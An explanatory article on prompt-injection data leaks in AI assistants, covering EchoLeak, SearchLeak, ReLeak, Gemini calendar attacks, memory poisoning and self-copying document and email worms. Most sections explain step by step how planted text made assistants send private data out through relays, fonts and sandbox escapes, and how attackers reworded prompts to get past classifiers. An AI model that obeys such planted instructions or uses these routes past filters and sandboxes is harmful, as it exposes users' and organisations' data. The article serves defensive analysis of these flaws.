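An image needs no click because the browser requests it automatically, as in the Bing Chat leak. The attacker's server can record the full address, including any text the model has added to it, without returning a picture. Reference-style images got past Copilot's filter, just as reference-style links did.

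ChatGPT once had the same weakness. Willison (2023) reported in April that Roman Samoilenko had used a single-pixel image to take chat data out of ChatGPT, after tricking the user into pasting in planted text. OpenAI began to address the weakness that December.

### An approved server that made the request

Copilot's content security policy should have blocked the image, since it did not list the attacker's server. But the list was much longer than Bing Chat's, in which Embrace The Red had found four permitted image sources in 2023. The Copilot list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, including 11 wildcards, each of which admits every server under a given name. The researchers looked for a listed server that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and internal websites, but it worked only if the victim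 accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, so they kept looking.

Microsoft Teams offered a better route through its preview service, which fetches the picture from an outside site and stores a copy when someone posts a link. The researchers put the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it, inside a request to this service. The policy allowed the employee's browser to contact Teams, which then contacted the attacker's site.

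The policy still worked as designed. It controls where the browser connects, not what a server does after receiving a request. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the Teams address as a relay by Microsoft's own servers, which is more accurate than Willison's (2025) term, "open redirect". A redirect would have told the browser itself to go to the attacker's server, and Ravia had ruled that out. A list of approved sites therefore gives little protection if any site on it forwards requests for outsiders.

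### What the employee would have noticed

Copilot normally cites its sources, so a reference to a stranger's email might have made the employee suspicious. The planted text asked the "recipient" never to mention the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. She might have seen a broken image. The usual phishing advice to avoid suspicious links would not have protected her.

The attack worked only if the user asked Copilot something close enough to one of the email's topics, so someone who never used Copilot would have lost nothing. It could take only what was in Copilot's context. That included the chat history, the emails and files retrieved for the conversation, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation, which Copilot loads in advance. A question about parental leave might have exposed a salary letter, but would have been unlikely to bring a merger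 plan into the context. A long conversation about the merger would have put far more data at risk.

No use of EchoLeak beyond the researchers' demonstration has been reported. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before any customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 14 June. Microsoft did not explain in its statement how it had checked, but it ran both Copilot and the relay in Teams, so it was in a better position to check than any customer.

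### Is "LLM scope violation" a new kind of flaw?

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection but considers that category too broad to help people build defences. He proposes a narrower category, "LLM scope violation", for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, instructions from outside the company made the model use data from inside it.

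His precedent is the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data to a piece of memory than it can hold. Naming one variety the "stack overflow" helped engineers develop a specific protection, in which the program keeps a known value next to the vulnerable memory and stops if that value changes.

Willison sees no new pattern here and no need for a new term, because models have never been able to take into account where the text in their context came from. The security company Field Effect also concludes that the technique is essentially prompt injection, though it acknowledges that earlier demonstrations needed more user interaction or had less effect.

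The term does describe a distinct group of attacks, because not all indirect injection uses private data. For example, planted text made Bing Chat offer a false gift card and deny Einstein's Nobel Prize without using any private data. But the first two conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, untrusted content and private data, already describe much the same group.

The definition is also hard to turn into a test. Suppose an employee asks Copilot to compare a supplier's quote with her department's budget. Copilot then has a legitimate reason to combine an outside email with internal data. If the quote also contains a request to state the budget ceiling in the reply, the model uses the same data from the same context, and only the source of the request is different. A product can detect that only if it tracks where each piece of text came from and what the user wanted, which is the aim of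 information-flow control. "Scope violation" describes the harm more exactly, but the cause is still indirect prompt injection.

Goldman's article makes the term even less clear by applying it to data that a model is not authorised to handle. Copilot was authorised to read all the data that leaked, but not to use it on a stranger's instructions.

### A second account and its remedies

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study written about two months after the disclosure, describes the same chain of steps. Reddy and Gujral worked entirely from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

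It also differs from Ravia's account in ways that affect the risk. Reddy and Gujral leave out the chunks on many topics, which makes the attack look as though it depended on luck. Their diagram shows the user asking for sensitive information, but in Ravia's account an ordinary question was enough. According to the diagram's caption, reference-style links bypassed the content security policy, but they bypassed only the filter on links.

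Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The Bing Chat leak of 2023 had already taken data from a live product without a click, although the user had to open the attacker's page. EchoLeak was new because the victim did not have to choose the hostile material.

The more useful part of the paper is its list of remedies, which includes a forecast of how well each would work against each step of the attack. The table below shows how the main remedies would apply to the employee's question and how well each is forecast to work against the automatic leak.

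| Remedy | Effect on the employee's question | Expected to stop the automatic leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text as untrusted | The model sees the false guide between tags and has instructions not to obey it | No |
| Use internal sources by default | Retrieval skips the email unless she asks for outside material | No |
| Restrict the format of answers | The product drops any formatting it has not approved | No |
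| List permitted link addresses | The product removes other addresses from the answer | Yes |
| Tighten the content security policy | The browser loads images from fewer servers | Yes |
| Load images through a signed relay | The relay rejects any address without a valid, unexpired signature | Yes |
| Ask for human approval | She must approve the use of outside content | Yes |
| Monitor outgoing data | The company looks for personal data and suspicious addresses in outgoing traffic | No |

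These forecasts should be read with caution. The paper refers once to "our tests", but it also states that no experiments were run, and the table's caption calls the table theoretical. The second row also conflicts with the paper's text, which says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context cannot influence the answer.

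Some of the defenses expected to work would do so only under certain conditions. A list of permitted addresses or a stricter security policy would still have let the image through if it allowed Teams. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing only the company's own servers, but Microsoft's own servers include Teams. The signed relay looks stronger because a model under an attacker's influence could not produce a valid signature for an address it had made up, but the relay would protect the data only if the product did not sign every address the model supplied.

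Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, administrators had no setting that could have prevented EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since begun stripping reference-style links and embedded images from outside content, and has reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. The first measure closes one route, but similar leaks later appeared through others. The second removes the attacker's text altogether, but an employee who turns it on can no longer ask Copilot about a supplier's email.

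## Why did similar leaks return after EchoLeak was fixed?

Between October 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed six more leaks, or sets of leaks, in Microsoft's assistants. Microsoft had fixed all of them by the time the researchers published. Similar leaks kept returning because most fixes blocked only one way of sending data out, while the model still followed planted instructions and new features gave it other ways.

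Adam Logue, a security researcher, found the first of the six, which is named after Mermaid, a notation for drawing diagrams. Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes it. The security company Varonis reported three more in *Reprompt* (2026), *SearchLeak* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026). Johann Rehberger, the blogger who reported the Bing Chat image leak in 2023, found CVE-2026-24299 and explains it in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026). The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, found the latest set, and Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) made it public on 3 December.

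In the table, "none" under clicks means the victim only had to use the assistant normally. Consumer Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for private users and is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Leak and date of disclosure | Product | Way in | Way out | Clicks | CVSS score | Report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mermaid, October 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hidden text in a spreadsheet | Link in a diagram | One | Not stated | 42 days |
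| Reprompt, January 2026 | Consumer Copilot | Link carrying instructions | Copilot opens a web address | One | Not stated | About 5 months |
| CVE-2026-24299, March 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shared document | Font loaded by a page preview | None | 5.3 | 140 days |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Link carrying instructions | Image fetched through Bing | One | 6.5 or 7.5 | Not stated |
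| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), August 2026 | Consumer Copilot | Link carrying instructions | Copilot opens a web address | One | 8.8 | About 8 months |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124115), December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image fetched through Bing | None | Not yet public | 87 to 109 days |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124132), December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Link in a new file, opened by a background service | None | Not yet public | 83 to 105 days |
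| ReLeak (CVE-2026-78501), December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Program code run by Copilot | None | 8.6 | 28 to 50 days |

Some of the repair times are approximate. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* says only that Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the low end of each range assumes the latest report date and the high end assumes the earliest. The August 2025 report date for Reprompt comes from uinat.pages.dev, a site that gets the disclosure date wrong. For SearchLeak, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the flaw's number on 30 April, which suggests it had the report by late April, and published the record on 4 June.

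The list is also incomplete. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) records another flaw, with a severity score of 7.5, that could disclose data from Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat. The number of disclosures also doesn't measure how insecure the product is, since more researchers may have been looking for flaws.

### SearchLeak and the search link

SearchLeak started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which most filters for suspicious links would let through. The link opened Copilot's search page, where employees look for company emails, meetings and files. As on many search sites, the link could include the search words, so the victim only had to click once and didn't have to type anything. Copilot passed those words straight to the model, which followed them as instructions.

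The planted text therefore reached the model as the user's own request. In EchoLeak, it had arrived among retrieved emails, where Microsoft at least had a classifier to detect it.

In Varonis' example, the instructions made Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in the answer into plain text, so that the browser would display the code without running it. But Copilot applied the safeguard only after the model had finished writing. Copilot shows an answer while the model is still producing it, so the browser had already requested the image by then.

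```
model writes       browser          answer is       safeguard turns
image code    -->  requests    -->  complete   -->  code into text
                   the image
                      |
                      v
                  Bing's image search --> attacker's server
```

Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. The safeguard had to wait for the end of the answer, so an image near the beginning would nearly always get through.

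The attacker next had to get past the content security policy, which blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from any Bing server. Bing has a search function that fetches a picture from a given address to analyse it. The attack used a request to that function containing the attacker's address, with the email title inside it. The browser contacted Bing, as the policy permitted, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Teams had served as the relay in the same way in EchoLeak.

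In Varonis' published example, the attack extracted the subject line of a single email, which contained a security code of the kind websites send to confirm a login. Stealing such a code can be enough to do harm. Varonis adds that an attacker could also have reached meeting notes, salary files and anything else the victim could open through Copilot. This follows from how Copilot works, although the example did not extract that much data.

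### ReLeak and its three ways out

Like EchoLeak, ReLeak started with an email and needed no click. According to the Cato report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot refused a direct instruction in the email but followed "a version presented as a routine business requirement". Rephrasing the instruction still worked almost two years after EchoLeak's finders had used similar wording to get past Microsoft's classifier.

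The researchers then demonstrated three ways of getting the data out.

```
                            +--> image in answer --> browser --> Bing --+
                            |                                           |
email --> context --> model +--> new file --> background service -------+--> attacker's
                            |                                           |    server
                            +--> program code --> sandbox --------------+
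```

The first ReLeak flaw closely resembled SearchLeak. Copilot put confidential text into an image address, and Bing fetched the address. TechRadar names Teams as the relay, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico name Bing. Cato began reporting the ReLeak flaws less than two months after Microsoft published the SearchLeak record, so Bing either soon became usable as a relay again or had remained usable throughout. Infosecurity Magazine does not say which Bing function was involved, and it may not have been the one used in SearchLeak.

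The second used Copilot's ability to create documents. Planted text made Copilot write a link containing the data into a new file, which it saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. A background service that inspects saved files then opened the link. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The data could leave after the conversation had ended. The content security policy did not block the request because it didn't go through a browser.

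The third used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run short programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocks outgoing traffic, but the researchers found ways around the block and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft had built a barrier here and it failed, whereas nobody had seen that Bing and the background service needed one. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September and the other two in November.

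Each of the three worked alone, so an attacker who lost one could still have used the other two. Cato did not run all three in a single attack.

### New features and new exits

Rehberger uses Willison's lethal trifecta to explain why Microsoft's repairs concentrate on the channels through which data can leave. Since Copilot has to read both private data and strangers' text, he considers the outgoing channel the only part of the trifecta that Microsoft can realistically control. But the number of outgoing channels increases as the product grows.

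Mermaid diagrams were one such addition. Logue hid instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel file. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot searched the company's email instead, encoded what it found and drew a diagram that looked like a login button. The button was a link whose address contained the encoded emails, so a user who clicked it to see the supposedly protected document sent the emails to the attacker. Logue took ideas for the hidden instructions from Microsoft's research on detecting when a model drifts from its task. Mermaid diagrams had already leaked data from Cursor, a program for writing code, without the user having to click anything.

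Rehberger's leak depended on an even newer feature. In September or October 2025 he noticed that Copilot could display a preview of a web page inside the chat, and on 16 October he reported a way to steal data through it. He had to get past several obstacles:

- The preview removed ordinary images. A style sheet, the part of a page that controls its appearance, could still load a background picture.
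- The content security policy restricted where pictures could come from. Its rules for fonts were looser, so he put the data into the address of a font.
- Copilot showed the page's code by default, and the preview loaded only if someone switched to it. He added a request for the preview to the planted text, and Copilot opened it.

In the resulting demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot, which found an email and sent out its contents. The leak also worked in Excel. Rehberger found that the content security policy varied between the programs Copilot runs in, and that some versions had entries that appeared to contain individual employees' user names. He concludes that the lists are managed too loosely to rely on.

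Copilot's memory, which keeps notes about a user between conversations, let an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. One of Rehberger's documents was a biography of Einstein with instructions in the middle. Copilot summarised it and asked whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored an instruction to send out any password the user mentioned in later conversations. Microsoft reported this fixed on 6 December 2025.

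CoSnitch included a similar flaw in consumer Copilot. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text in the page could add a note to Copilot's memory. The note stayed until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one test, Varonis used such a note to make Copilot describe a known security flaw as posing no risk.

### Small web flaws with a mailbox behind them

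Two of the three flaws in SearchLeak are of types that web developers have known for years. One is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to request an address the attacker has chosen. An attacker who can only make Bing fetch a public picture learns little more than that Bing visited. The late clean-up of Copilot's answers was also of limited use to an attacker who could not influence their content.

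Copilot made both flaws much more useful to an attacker. The link let the attacker decide what Copilot wrote, and Copilot could search a mailbox for something worth sending. The address that Bing fetched then contained a login code. As Varonis points out, the attack needed all the flaws, so a security team that judged each separately could reasonably have rated them as minor.

Standard severity scores do not capture this well. For flaws like these, a CVSS score is the sum of a figure for harm and a figure for ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place. Applying the published formula to the ratings for two of the leaks gives:

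```
                                   harm     ease     sum     score
CVE-2026-24299                     3.595  + 1.620  = 5.215    5.3
SearchLeak, counting the click     3.595  + 2.835  = 6.430    6.5
SearchLeak, no click counted       3.595  + 3.887  = 7.482    7.5
```

All three lines have the grade "high" for loss of confidentiality. CVSS has only two other grades, "low" and "none", so a flaw that exposes one confidential file can get the same grade as one that exposes everything an employee can open.

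The CVSS scores differ only in their ratings for ease of attack. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows that Microsoft considered Rehberger's attack complex and dependent on some action by the user, which lowered the score to 5.3. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes SearchLeak's lower score to Microsoft, which counted the click, and the higher one to the US National Vulnerability Database, which did not. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) shows that Microsoft rated CVE-2026-24299 critical on its own severity scale despite the medium CVSS score. A company that ranked vulnerabilities by CVSS score alone would have given that leak a low priority.

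### Did the repairs cover whole classes of flaw?

After Reprompt, Microsoft said it was continuing to strengthen its layers of defence to prevent similar exploits, according to CyberMaterial. Some of the later leaks used the same methods, which makes it possible to check whether those defences worked.

Reprompt relied on a link containing instructions that consumer Copilot ran as soon as the page opened. Copilot removed private data from any web address it was about to visit, but only on the first attempt, so Varonis asked it to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret, only the second request contained the secret. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on what Copilot had already revealed, so the original link did not show what the attacker wanted. This exchange continued even if the victim closed the page.

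*Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) dates Varonis's disclosure of Reprompt to 14 January, when Microsoft's patch was already out. CoSnitch attacked the same product with the same type of link. An ordinary link now only filled in the text box and left the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the address made the request run automatically. Varonis had reported this to Microsoft in December, a month before the Reprompt patch, but Microsoft did not patch CoSnitch until 18 August.

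SearchLeak worked through a link in the business product, where Varonis had expected stricter protection. The January repair therefore did not solve the general problem of links that carry instructions. The general problem of relays on Microsoft's approved servers also remained. EchoLeak used a relay through Teams, and SearchLeak and ReLeak later used one through Bing.

Microsoft's fix for Mermaid was better. It removed clickable links from Copilot's diagrams, so attackers can no longer use them to extract data, whatever text they plant. None of the later leaks in the table used diagrams. This kind of fix protects the whole of one feature, but not other features that can load a font or open a link.

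The number of products adds to the difficulty. Rehberger cites a count of more than 80 products called Copilot, and the ones he tested had different tools and security policies. A team that fixes one product may not know that another has the same weakness.

Leaks through links that carry instructions should be easier to prevent than leaks through retrieved text. If a product always waits for the user to press Enter, a link can't run a request before the user has a chance to see it, although the user might still press Enter without reading it. There is no equivalent safeguard for retrieved text, because the assistant has to read it.

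Rehberger recommends a broader repair for the exits, which is to let the assistant open a public address by itself only if the company's search engine has already indexed it. He says Google and ChatGPT already use this rule. An address containing a stolen password would not be in the index, so the assistant would not open it. Attackers could still leak small amounts, for example by having one indexed page for each letter of the alphabet and getting the assistant to visit them in the order that spells out the data. Rehberger did not think Copilot had such a rule when he wrote in 2026. The rule would have obstructed most of the leaks in the table if it had applied to every Microsoft service that fetches addresses, including Bing and the background service.

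### Harder attacks and no known victims

Microsoft's repairs have made some attacks harder. In 2023 attackers could take data out of Bing Chat with planted text and one ordinary image. SearchLeak needed three flaws that worked in sequence, and Rehberger had to find a way around the image filter, the picture rules and the hidden preview. With each added barrier, an attacker must find another way through, and Microsoft can break the chain by fixing that flaw. The improvement is uneven, since asking twice was enough to defeat a safeguard in Reprompt.

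Customers also get the repairs without doing anything, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and can change it for everyone at once. Ordinary office programs stay vulnerable until each company installs an update, which can take months. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that users did not need to act, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes the CoSnitch repair as server-side too.

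Nobody has reported a theft from a customer through any of these flaws. Microsoft's records mark SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299 as not exploited, as STAR Labs shows. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. This is somewhat reassuring, but customers would find such thefts hard to notice. The outgoing request in CoSnitch looked like the request Copilot makes when it opens any other page, and according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log. Microsoft can examine its own servers, so its records deserve more weight than the lack of customer reports. Microsoft has also found links that carry instructions in use outside research, in "Summarize with AI" buttons, though those planted product recommendations and did not steal data.

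Flaws are becoming easier to find, and Copilot itself can help with the search. Rehberger asked it to build a page using every method it could list for loading external content, and one method got past the image filter. Varonis found the undocumented setting behind CoSnitch by asking Copilot why a link could not run a request automatically. Copilot gave a technical explanation with each refusal, and one explanation included the setting and the protections meant to disable it. A model's explanation of how it works may be made up, so Varonis built the link to check, and it worked.

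Cato used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot. An attacker could do the same and would have no reason to report the results. Microsoft could also test each new feature this way before release, with the advantage of knowing which of its services fetch outside addresses.

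## What changes when the assistant can act, remember and write documents?

The leaks in Microsoft's assistants all needed a way to send data out, such as an image address or a font. Planted text can do other kinds of harm when an assistant can do more. An assistant with tools can act on false information in the text, one with memory can carry the text's instructions into later conversations, and one that writes shared documents can pass those instructions on to colleagues.

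### Calendar invitations that trigger actions

In January 2026 the company Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini that let an attacker use calendar events both to give the assistant instructions and to extract private data. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar, including the invitation. It then wrote a summary of that day's private meetings into a new event and gave the victim a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

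```
attacker's invitation --> calendar --> context --> model --> harmless answer

|

v
        attacker <-- shared calendar <-- new event listing private meetings
```

Google has since repaired the flaw. A content security policy would not have helped, because the browser never had to contact the attacker's server. Data could leak through any tool that writes to a place an outsider can read.

A year earlier, in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) had attacked Gemini through calendar invitations. They used their own accounts to test Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They put the instructions in the title of an invitation, or sometimes in the subject line of an email. An attacker needed only the victim's email address, as long as the victim's calendar accepted invitations from strangers.

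Google had built a safeguard against this kind of attack. Gemini has a central model that plans the work and separate agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and smart-home devices. Only the central model can start an agent, so a calendar entry should not be able to make the calendar agent open a window. But the calendar agent passes its results to the central model, and those results included the planted title, which contained an instruction to wait until the user typed a common reply such as "thanks". When the user did, the central model started the smart-home agent itself, which the rule allowed. Rehberger also used delayed tool calls against Copilot, according to Embrace The Red.

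In this way the researchers opened a window, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights in a flat. They deleted calendar events and made the assistant read out abuse. On Android phones, Gemini could also start other apps, which let the researchers do the following:

- start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user
- begin a file download
- estimate the user's location from the internet address of the phone
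- send the titles of six meetings, or the subject line of an email, to an outside server

The paper counts 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but its text supports the claim that the researchers ran the attack in only 11 of them. For the other three, they argued that their spam test would work equally well for phishing, relied on someone else's demonstration for disinformation, and described a worm without releasing one.

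### How the study scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use to assess security risks. The impact of an attack is its worst rating for money, daily operations, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. Each score runs from 0 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack.

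```
without defences:  (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.50    very likely
with defences:     (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17    unlikely
```

A grid then combines impact and likelihood. The boiler attack has a moderate impact and is very likely, so its risk is high. The Zoom attack's risk is critical because of the loss of privacy. Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high or worse, or 71 per cent, although the paper gives 73.

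The second line of the calculation assumes that Google adopts defences the researchers propose, including isolation between agents and user confirmation. They conclude that no risk would then be worse than medium. The margin is very small, because the "unlikely" band ends at 1.2. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and the six most serious risks would go back to high. The likelihood score also measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it, and the paper gives no success rates over repeated trials.

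The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos demonstrating them. By then, Google had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers to detect planted instructions, and stricter handling of web addresses. Miggo's later attack still got Gemini to create an event without the victim's approval, so those measures did not cover every action that could leak data.

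An assistant can also prepare a harmful action and leave the user to complete it. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found three ways for an outside email to manipulate Copilot in Outlook. In one, Copilot put internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker. In another, it changed the meeting times in a daily summary. In the third, the email contained a fake tool result, and Copilot told the user that the organisation was under cyberattack. The fake could pass for a real result because both reach the model as text in the same context. Microsoft's fix works only if the customer has turned on a setting that labels outside senders.

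### Notes that outlast the conversation

A planted calendar invitation can take effect more than once. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes this as persistence that depends on retrieval, because the instructions return to the context when the user asks about their calendar, though not every time. Deleting the invitation ends the attack. A saved memory is harder to remove, because the assistant keeps its own copy of the instruction and can use it in conversations about other subjects.

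Microsoft (2026) explains that memory lets an attacker prepare an attack in stages instead of having to succeed within a single prompt. For example, an email might get the assistant to save a false bank account number for a supplier, which the assistant would then use weeks later when the user asks it to prepare a payment. Assistants usually save memories in the background, so the user may have no natural moment to object. Investigators also have more trouble tracing the harm to its cause.

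Måløy demonstrated memory poisoning on a released product. In June 2026 he disclosed that a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary. According to iTnews, the memory persisted across web and work sessions until the user deleted it, and Microsoft fixed the flaw for all customers. CoSnitch included a similar weakness.

The highest success rate, 98.2 per cent of attempts, comes from a research system. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory using only queries. The rate measures how often the records were planted, not the harm they later caused. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that unfold over several sessions, so buyers have no common test for comparing how well products resist them.

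### Morris II and the email assistant

The mock email worm of 2023 spread by writing to all of the user's contacts. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes one that spread when other people wrote to the user. It was named Morris II after the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released on the internet in 1988.

It relied on a passage that makes a model repeat the passage in its output. If *G* is the model, *x* the passage, and *w* and *y* the text around it:

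```
G(w + x + y) = payload + x
```

The payload is the harmful part of the output, which in this test was a list of email addresses and phone numbers from the user's mail. Because the output also contains *x*, the next model that reads it may repeat the process.

The researchers wrote an email assistant that answered every message automatically, using similar past emails as context. Suppose the attacker has sent the passage to Anna, whose assistant has stored it. Ben later writes to Anna about something else. If Anna's assistant retrieves the attacker's email as context, it sends Ben a reply that contains the passage and her contacts' details. Ben's assistant stores that reply, and people who write to Ben may then receive copies.

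```
attacker --> Anna's stored mail --> automatic reply --> Ben's stored mail --> ...

^

|
                                  Ben writes to Anna
```

The test used 50 real emails from one researcher's account, half received and half sent. The researchers used each of the 25 received emails in turn as the new message and varied the number of stored emails in the context from 5 to 50, for a total of 250 queries. The chance of spreading is the chance that retrieval finds the planted email times the chance that the model then copies the passage and leaks data.

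| Model | Emails in context | Retrieval finds the planted email | Model copies the passage and leaks data | Reported rate of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10 to 20 incoming emails |
| Gemini Pro | 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2 to 5 |
| Gemini Pro | 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 |
| GPT-4 | 5 to 10 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10 to 20 |
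| GPT-4 | 15 to 50 | 10–100% | 30–50% | Once in 2 to 5 |

A larger context made retrieval more likely but copying less reliable. The retrieval rates were high largely because the mailbox was tiny, since an assistant that reads all 50 stored emails cannot miss the planted one.

The worm would also have been easy to notice. Each reply visibly opened with the planted passage, and the stolen details went to the person being answered, who would usually not be the attacker. A second version hid the instructions in an image and targeted an assistant that chose its next step from the model's output, so the message could spread as soon as it arrived. The researchers confined both versions to a laboratory.

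*AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II for running only in a synthetic or narrow setting. It reports an attack that spread through several steps in a production-scale network of AI agents, and claims to be the first to show the full sequence from infection to lasting control to further spread. Such networks differ from the email and document programs most office workers use.

### Word documents that copied their instructions

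*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, July 2026) describes a test on an office product already on sale. In the test, hidden instructions in a Word document made Copilot alter a new document and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then affect others, even after someone had deleted the original.

Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. When the employee uses it as a source for a financial report, Copilot changes the report's internal figures. A colleague later uses that report to draft another. In the demonstration, Copilot halved the figures. The instructions to do so were in white, eight-point text, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Copilot could still read them because it discards colour and font size before passing the text to the model.

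The worm cannot spread without people. Someone has to ask Copilot to draft or edit a document using the infected file, then save and share the result, and someone else has to use that result in another Copilot task. These are ordinary office habits, and none requires clicking a suspicious link. According to iTnews, Copilot can find the infected file by itself when it searches OneDrive for relevant material, so the user may not need to choose it.

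Microsoft received the report on 6 March and confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Its first fix, a new editing mode for Copilot, went live on 3 April. Six days later, Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked but a new version did. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as a second fix. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6.

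Måløy published on 28 July, after 144 days, while the attack still worked. He withheld the wording and argued that companies could not reduce a risk they did not know about. He advised customers to check outside documents before using them with Copilot and to review its output before sharing it. This advice is sensible, but checking a long report for one altered figure could take much of the time that Copilot was meant to save.

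Måløy gives no success rate, so nobody can work out how far the worm would spread in a real company. Whether the worm keeps spreading depends on how many new infected documents each one produces on average. If colleagues use each infected document in three Copilot drafts and the instructions survive in half of them, the average is 1.5, and the number of newly infected documents grows with each round. If the instructions survive in only a quarter of the drafts, the average is 0.75 and the worm dies out.

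A worm can keep spreading through two channels together even if it would die out in either one alone. Suppose each infected document leads to 0.6 new infected documents and 0.5 infected mailboxes, and each infected mailbox leads to 0.6 new infected mailboxes and 0.5 infected documents. Each infection then produces 1.1 new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calculates a growth factor of 1.092 per round for a similar case with two classes of agents. Isolating the agents from outside content and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381. Those inputs are also assumptions, but the calculation shows why a company should assess its email and document assistants together.

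### An attacker who stays in the conversation

Most planted instructions don't change after the attacker writes them, but *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how an attacker could control a victim's Copilot for as long as the connection lasted. Lahav works for Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of a data-security company.

The attack began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. Hidden text made Copilot run code, which escaped from the sandbox and opened a connection to the attacker. The attacker could then type a request, read Copilot's full answer and decide what to ask next, with access to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8.

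```
document --> Copilot --> code escapes the sandbox --> attacker types a request
                ^                                               |
                |                                               |
                +---------------- answer and next request ------+
```

Reprompt had already let an attacker's server carry on a similar exchange by using Copilot's normal ability to open web addresses. Lahav acknowledges that the two attacks are closely related but points out that ChatMate had to break through a barrier meant to cut the code off from the network. ReLeak's third flaw also provided a way past that barrier. An attacker with this kind of control does not need to guess in advance which data will be worth stealing.

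### Connecting a chatbot to mail and files

A chatbot that is connected to a mailbox and can open web addresses meets Willison's three conditions for data theft: it reads text written by strangers, has access to private data, and can send that data out.

In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which reads many sources and writes a report. In Radware's demonstration, a user who had connected Gmail asked Deep Research to go through their inbox. Hidden instructions in one email made ChatGPT collect personal details from other emails and put them into a web address, which it opened from OpenAI's own servers. The request did not pass through the victim's browser or company network, so security tools there could not detect it.

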